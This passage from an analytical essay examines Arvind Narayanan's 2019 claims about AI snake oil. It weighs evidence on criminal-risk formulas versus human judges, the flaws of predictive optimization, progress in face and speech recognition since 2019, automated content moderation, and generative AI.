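Recht thinks this result follows largely from scoring the contest by average error, which favours predicting the average outcome for people with identical records. Suppose three in ten people with identical records commit another crime. A formula that gives everyone in this group a 30% risk will have an average squared error of 0.21. An expert might give half the group a 10% risk and the other half 50%. If both halves actually reoffend at the same rate, the expert's average squared error will be 0.25.

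An expert can still beat a formula by noticing something that the record leaves out. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who made the case for formulas in 1954, gave the example of a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. Meehl proposed counting how often experts are right when they overrule the formula, and said they should stop overruling it if they are usually wrong.

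Dressel and Farid's online volunteers seem to contradict this evidence, since they did almost as well as COMPAS. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues replied in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that the experiment made the task unusually easy. The volunteers saw only a few facts, nearly all of them good predictors of crime, and learned after each answer whether it was right. A judge gets much more information, some of it irrelevant, and rarely learns what happened afterwards.

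Lin and colleagues tested this explanation with 645 new volunteers. Under the original conditions they got almost the same result: the volunteers were 64% accurate and COMPAS was 65% accurate. For violent crime, the volunteers were 83% accurate with feedback but only 60% accurate without it, while COMPAS was 89% accurate. The volunteers greatly overestimated how common violent crime was, even though the researchers had told them the true rate.

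Extra information also helped the formulas more than the volunteers. In one state, Lin and colleagues provided 15 facts about each person, including details of work and drug use. Of the people who later returned to prison, 58% were in the half of the group that the volunteers considered riskiest, compared with 50% expected for a random half. The figure was 74% for an existing questionnaire and 80% for the researchers' own logistic regression. So two features are not always enough, although a regression with 15 is still a simple model.

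The volunteers weren't judges, but a 2018 study examined judges' bail decisions. In it, Jon Kleinberg, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and their colleagues found that judges release many high-risk defendants while jailing low-risk ones. They estimated that using an algorithm to choose whom to detain could reduce detentions by about 40% without increasing crime. If that is right, a weak predictor could keep many people out of jail.

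However, the estimate came from a simulation. Researchers can't observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so they infer it from similar defendants whom other judges released. The simulation also assumes that courts follow the algorithm, but real judges can ignore it.

Much of this evidence is consistent with the talk, since Narayanan said in his slides that simple formulas often beat experts. The seller of a complex commercial tool, to defend it against the key claim, would have to show that it beats both a points table and a judge.

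### When a prediction changes what happens

A model that predicts better than people may still not improve anyone's life. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, which Narayanan co-wrote, describes contrasting results from education. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, an advising programme that used student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. A study of Wisconsin's statewide system for predicting which pupils would drop out suggested that it had little or no effect on their success.

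The studies don't show that Georgia State had the better predictions, because its trial tested the whole programme, which gave students advice as well as monitoring them. A warning does nothing for a pupil if the school can't offer help. Staff may also ignore the software, as caseworkers largely did in another trial with a tool that recommended programmes for unemployed people.

An agency that offers help can spend money on better predictions or on reaching more people. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares the two by calculating how many of the people in greatest need the agency would find. If the agency can check only a fifth of a population and its model has an R² of 0.25, it would find about 44% of the worst-off fifth, according to the paper's formula, which assumes bell-shaped distributions. It would find 20% by picking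 people at random.

Raising the R² to 0.45, a very large improvement by the standards of the Fragile Families Challenge, would increase the share of people who need help that the model finds to about 54%. Checking twice as many people with the original model would increase it to about 69%. Hiring staff to do the extra checks may cost more than improving the model, but Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues found a similar pattern in data on hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers. Their calculation assumes that checking someone who doesn't need help does no harm, so it doesn't apply to decisions about jail.

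### From accuracy to legitimacy

Narayanan's later work relies less on the claim that predictions are inaccurate. *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), which he wrote with Wang, Kapoor and others, defines *predictive optimization* as using machine learning to predict a person's future outcome and basing a decision about that person on the prediction. He and his co-authors reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 possible examples. They then examined eight with especially large effects on people's lives, including the crime-risk tool COMPAS and the hiring platform HireVue.

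They identified seven flaws that they consider hard to fix by technical means:

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may lead to a bad decision | Setting higher bail for risky defendants can make them more likely to reoffend |
| The data may measure the wrong thing | A health tool used patients' costs to represent their medical needs |
| The people scored may differ from those in the training data | In some places that used one bail tool, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its training data |
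| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A hospital tool for detecting sepsis had an AUC of 0.63 in an outside test, after its maker had claimed at least 0.76 |
| Performance may differ between groups | Oregon withdrew a child-welfare tool after criticism of racial bias in a similar one |
| People may be unable to contest a decision | Dutch authorities using an algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud |
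| People may change their behaviour to suit the score | A proposed kidney-transplant score would have given patients a reason to neglect their kidneys |

Most of these flaws could remain even if the predictions were very accurate. A model that perfectly predicted arrests would still reproduce any racial bias in policing. Wang and colleagues therefore conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, unless their developers can show that they avoid these flaws. This moves the burden of proof from the people affected to the developers. The researchers also offer 27 questions that campaigners can use to challenge a system.

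Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in a newsletter summary, *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, that every flaw applied to all eight systems. But Wang and colleagues marked some of the evidence for this as partial or circumstantial. The sepsis example also poorly illustrates the limits on predicting social outcomes. Sepsis is a medical condition, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites another warning system whose introduction was followed by fewer deaths.

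A more basic reply is that human decisions have many of the same flaws. Judges also set bail that may make reoffending more likely, and they can treat racial groups differently. Inzlicht argues that an algorithm's bias is at least easier to find and correct. After researchers found that the health tool underestimated Black patients' needs, they changed what it predicted and largely removed the bias. Recht adds that Burgess hoped a formula would make parole more liberal, and that limiting biased judges' discretion might make the system more just.

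These replies weaken the case for treating machine learning as illegitimate by default while leaving human discretion in place. They are less effective against the objection that people cannot contest decisions based on it. Someone scored by a secret model may not know which fact to dispute. By contrast, judges can explain their reasons and a higher court can review them, and a defendant with a published points table can check the total and correct a mistaken entry.

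## How perception, automated judgment and generative AI have fared since 2019

In the 2019 slides, Narayanan was "comfortable predicting" that face recognition would get much more accurate, and it did. His claim that AI already matched or exceeded human accuracy at every perception task on his list was too sweeping, at least for speech.

### Face recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-recognition programs on photographs that their developers never see. In its largest test, a program searches the police mugshots of 12 million people for a match to a new photograph. The program can miss someone who is in the database, or raise a false alarm by naming someone when the person in the photograph isn't there. A detective looking for leads may want the closest match every time and check it by eye. An agency that can't check every result sets a minimum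 score for a match, which reduces false alarms but causes more misses.

Two months before the talk, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reported that the best program failed to rank the right person first in 0.31% of searches, or 0.13% after excluding mislabelled and unsuitable pictures. With false alarms limited to 1 in 1,000 searches for people outside the database, the best program missed 5.8% of the people in it.

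The Japanese company NEC made the leading programs in that test. NEC (2019) announced an error rate of 0.5% with 12 million people. The best rate was 0.07% in March 2025, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*, and NEC (2026) reported 0.06% from NIST's February 2026 results. NEC (2025) said its 2025 figure is the miss rate when 0.3% of searches produce false alarms. The company gave no false-alarm rate for 2019, so the apparent eightfold improvement may rest on figures that aren't comparable.

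A more cautious comparison uses NIST's corrected 2019 figure of 0.13%, which was measured with no limit on false alarms. The 2026 program missed about half as many people even with a limit. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its program had taken first place in the 12-million-person test and that its errors on visa and border photographs had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

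Patrick Grother, who runs tests of this kind at NIST, gave a talk titled *Face Recognition: A Solved Problem?* in June 2026. He had put a 2004 portrait of himself among the photographs of 12 million other people and searched for it with later pictures of himself. Programs found the portrait even when he searched with a picture in full profile. He said a search will succeed every time if the program is recent and among the best, the person is in the database, the earlier photograph isn't too old, and the new one is genuine and reasonably clear.

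Those conditions exclude a lot of real photographs. In the 2019 tests, Grother and his colleagues also used pictures taken by journalists and amateurs. The best of eight programs missed 31% of people when false alarms were limited to 1 in 100 searches. In 2026 Grother listed very poor images, long-term ageing, children's faces and injuries as the main remaining causes of misses. Twins cause false alarms, and about 3% of American babies are twins or other multiples.

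False matches are also much more common in some groups than in others. Grother showed results for one program that compared pairs of men aged 20 to 35, using a fixed minimum score for a match. It wrongly matched two men born in Poland in about 1 in 24,000 comparisons, but two men born in Ghana in about 1 in 1,550. Narayanan worried that accurate programs could be used to follow people everywhere, but inaccuracy is still the problem for a man whom the police wrongly identify.

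### Speech and scans

Researchers usually score transcription by word error rate: the number of words a program gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. Word accuracy is 100% minus that rate. De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, asked 20 people to transcribe English sentences, some of them with background noise, and gave the same recordings to several programs:

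| | Word accuracy, clean speech | Word accuracy, noisy speech |
|---|---|---|
| Human listeners | 95.1% | 85.6% |
| QuartzNet, a compact program from 2019 | 94.6% | 58.2% |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 98.1% | 94.1% |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 97.0% | 95.0% |

QuartzNet, released a month before the talk, was about as good as the listeners on clean speech and far worse in noise, although it was a small program and not the best available in 2019. The newer programs beat the listeners on both clean and noisy speech.

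Whisper can get stuck repeating itself, a failure that the averages hide. In one case it inserted so many extra words that its accuracy came out at −2,061%. De Oliveira and colleagues counted negative scores as zero so that a few such breakdowns would not dominate the results. They had told their human listeners to mark anything they couldn't make out, which is safer in a medical or legal transcript than making up fluent text.

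People can also do better than these 20 listeners did. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) compared a program's transcripts of 600 clips from American radio with human transcripts and found a word error rate of 5.14%. When a second person transcribed 100 of the clips, the two human versions differed by 2.57%. Narayanan said in 2019 that AI had caught up with people at transcription, but by that standard this program made about twice as many errors as a person.

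The accuracy of speech recognition also depends on who is speaking. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 study in which five commercial programs had an average word error rate of 35% for African American speakers and 19% for white speakers. Its own test of four programs found a smaller gap, 20% against 15%. But that test involved only four speakers from each group, reading lists of words, and the programs dated from 2022, so it is weak evidence of the gap today. *The PARLO Dementia Corpus* (2026) tested three more recent programs on German speech. All three made more errors for people with mild cognitive impairment than for healthy people, and even more for people with dementia.

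Narayanan's slides gave no figures for medical scans, and he and Kapoor later sounded much less impressed. In *A sneak peek into the book*, a 2022 post in the AI Snake Oil newsletter, they wrote that "AI for healthcare has been failure after failure." They were replying to the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. They pointed out that six years later, AI had not come close to replacing radiologists.

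This is hard to reconcile with the slides. If AI already read scans at least as well as people in 2019, Hinton was right about accuracy two years before his deadline. Part of the explanation may be that radiologists also advise other doctors on which scan to order and take responsibility for the diagnosis, so a program could match them on a set of test images without replacing any of them.

"Healthcare" covers prediction as well as perception. In their book, Narayanan and Kapoor describe software that predicts how long patients on Medicare, the American insurance scheme for older people, will need care. It estimated that an 85-year-old would be ready to leave in 17 days. Her insurance payments stopped on that basis, though she was still in severe pain and couldn't push a walker without help. That failure has no bearing on whether software can find a tumour in a scan. In the 2022 post, they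 chose radiology as their example and judged the software by whether doctors had lost their jobs, which is a poor measure of its accuracy and an even worse measure of whether it helps patients.

### Why judgment is different

Narayanan expected automated judgment always to make some errors because reasonable people disagree about the correct decision. For example, suppose 70% of moderators would call a certain post hate speech. A program that always gives the majority's answer will agree with a randomly chosen moderator 70% of the time, while two randomly chosen moderators will agree with each other only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

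So a program can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, but on posts like this one, 70% agreement is the best any person or program can do, regardless of training. A fair test of automated moderation or essay grading therefore has to measure how often people agree, as the radio study did for transcription. Even then, a high score shows only that the program has learned the majority's view, not that the majority is right, and a student with an unusual but excellent essay may have good reason to appeal.

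In their 2022 post, Narayanan and Kapoor gave two reasons why AI would not solve content moderation. The first was that it is bad at understanding context. For example, a man photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor, and Google's software mistook the picture for child sexual abuse imagery. Google closed his account and reported him to the police. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that programs might someday overcome this problem. Their deeper objection was that "AI can't make policy, only implement it." People first have to decide what to allow, and a program can then learn the rule from thousands of examples that moderators have labelled as acceptable or not.

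This objection no longer holds up well as a claim about what AI can do. A language model can draft a moderation policy and apply a written rule to a new kind of post without thousands of labelled examples. The objection is much stronger as a claim about who should have the authority to set the rules. A platform's rules determine whose speech it will remove, and people whose speech is removed may reasonably want to know who made the rules and how to challenge them.

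In a 2025 talk at MIT, Narayanan discussed a candidate for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, who had promised to leave every decision to a chatbot. He said that politics is messy because it is where people settle their deepest disputes, so automating it misses the point. This objection would apply even if the chatbot gave excellent advice. In the same talk he described automated content moderation as overhyped, a milder criticism than calling it snake oil.

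### Ambiguity, the future and irreducible error

The slides use ambiguity to separate perception from judgment, and the unknowable future to explain why social outcomes are hard to predict. Narayanan's later account relies instead on irreducible error. The three explanations give different answers for some familiar tasks:

| Task | Do people dispute the right answer? | Does the answer lie in the future? | How much error would the best model make? |
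|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting rain tomorrow | No | Yes | Fairly little |
| Forecasting rain on one day next month | No | Yes | A lot |
| Detecting a deepfake | No | No | More as fakes improve |
| Predicting job performance from body language | Sometimes | Yes | Probably a lot |

Weather forecasts are evidence against the idea that a task is impossible because it involves predicting the future. Forecasters can measure the air and sea and calculate what will happen next, but small measurement errors grow with time. Irreducible error fits this pattern better, since it can be low for tomorrow's forecast and high for next month's.

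Predicting what people will do is difficult partly because the future is uncertain and partly because a model can lack relevant facts about the present. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine three defendants with the same age, number of past offences and family history. One is deeply remorseful, another was arrested by mistake, and the third is "itching to finish the job." A model would give all three the same risk score, although these differences already exist on the day of the hearing.

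A task can also be hard when it has a clear answer that lies in the past. A student either used AI or didn't, but if a person and a chatbot could have written the same paragraph, the text alone isn't enough to tell which of them did. In 2025 Narayanan grouped tools meant to detect whether a student used AI with criminal risk prediction and video interviews, saying that they "just don't work" as things stood. He also said the detection tools are more likely to flag students who are not native speakers of English.

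Faked photographs raise the same problem. Grother discussed morphs, images that blend two faces so that two people can use one passport. A program trained on morphs from one piece of software can detect them well but does less well on morphs made by other methods. Detection is more reliable at a border, where the program can also compare the passport picture with a live photograph of the traveller. The extra photograph lowers the irreducible error, much as a better survey might have lowered it for some of the Fragile Families children.

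Irreducible error is therefore the most useful of the three explanations, but a buyer can't look it up before choosing a program. A poor score may mean that the task can't be done well or that the program is bad. The video-interview software whose scores changed when a journalist added a bookshelf was plainly bad, whatever the limits of the task. The concept doesn't apply well to making deepfakes, because there is no single correct picture to measure error against.

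### Generative AI and the new categories

Deepfakes were the only generative AI on the slides. Narayanan classed them as perception because of how programs made them at the time, but later image generators such as DALL-E 2 work differently.

In the 2022 post, Narayanan and Kapoor asked why AI was so good at creating images, such as DALL-E 2's astronaut on a horse, and so bad at predicting crime. They argued that AI had made massive progress where there is "little uncertainty or ambiguity", as in Go, which has clear rules and lets a program generate unlimited data by playing against itself. But a request for an astronaut on a horse is ambiguous, and this makes the task easier because countless different pictures would satisfy it. Disagreement over the right answer causes trouble when a program has to choose one and the choice affects someone, as when it decides whether to remove a post.

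The talk's three categories remained in use for a while after ChatGPT arrived. Raconteur's *Generative AI regulation is important for its progress* still described perception, automated judgment and predictive AI, with no category for chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 book instead covers predictive AI, generative AI and the AI that social media companies use to moderate content separately. They called progress in generative AI "genuine and remarkable" but the products immature, unreliable and prone to misuse. Predictive AI, in contrast, often "does not work at all", they wrote.

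These categories describe what people use AI for, and one program can belong to several. LifeSentence, which forecasts events in people's lives, began as a language model. An AI interviewer generates questions and assesses the answers. Calling such a tool generative doesn't make its forecasts more reliable.

At MIT in 2025, Narayanan also used a chart that separated how well a product works from how much harm it does. He classed video interviews and criminal risk scores as harmful because they don't work, mass surveillance by face recognition as harmful because it works, and autocomplete as working with little harm. The 2019 scheme had left out self-driving cars, along with the rest of robotics. He now said they presented "solvable engineering problems" and expected people to take them for granted one day. The chart handles face recognition better than the original slide, where a reader could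 mistake "genuine, rapid progress" for approval.

He also offered a test for generative AI, which can produce convincing but false statements. Before using it for a task, people should be able to explain why checking its answer is easier than doing the task themselves. As an example of a good use, he described a small game he had AI write to teach his daughter fractions. He could see at once whether it worked, and it didn't matter if they threw it away after 15 minutes. A forecast about a defendant fails this test because nobody can check it until long after the judge has acted on it.

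### Human-level AI

The slides also briefly covered AI that could do everything people can. Narayanan said the American public expected all jobs to be automated within ten years. He added that experts put human-level AI about 50 years away, and that even they tended to be "wildly optimistic". He worried that policymakers who believed a transformation was imminent would set the wrong priorities.

By late 2026, several leading AI researchers expected human-level AI within a few years. If they are right, the experts of 2019 were much too cautious, and the public's guess was closer. But Narayanan's point was that such forecasts have a bad record. At MIT in 2025, he recalled that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference thought ten people could make very substantial progress towards human-level AI in two months.

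He also gave a reason to expect delay. In his view, human intelligence owes less to biology than to knowledge that people have built up with the help of technology. They learned from large experiments on people which medicines and economic policies work. An AI would also need experiments to go beyond existing knowledge, and society won't let it run them on millions of people without oversight. This is a good reason to expect slower progress in medicine or economic policy than in computing. It applies much less to mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many answers without experimenting on anybody, and where AI has advanced especially fast.
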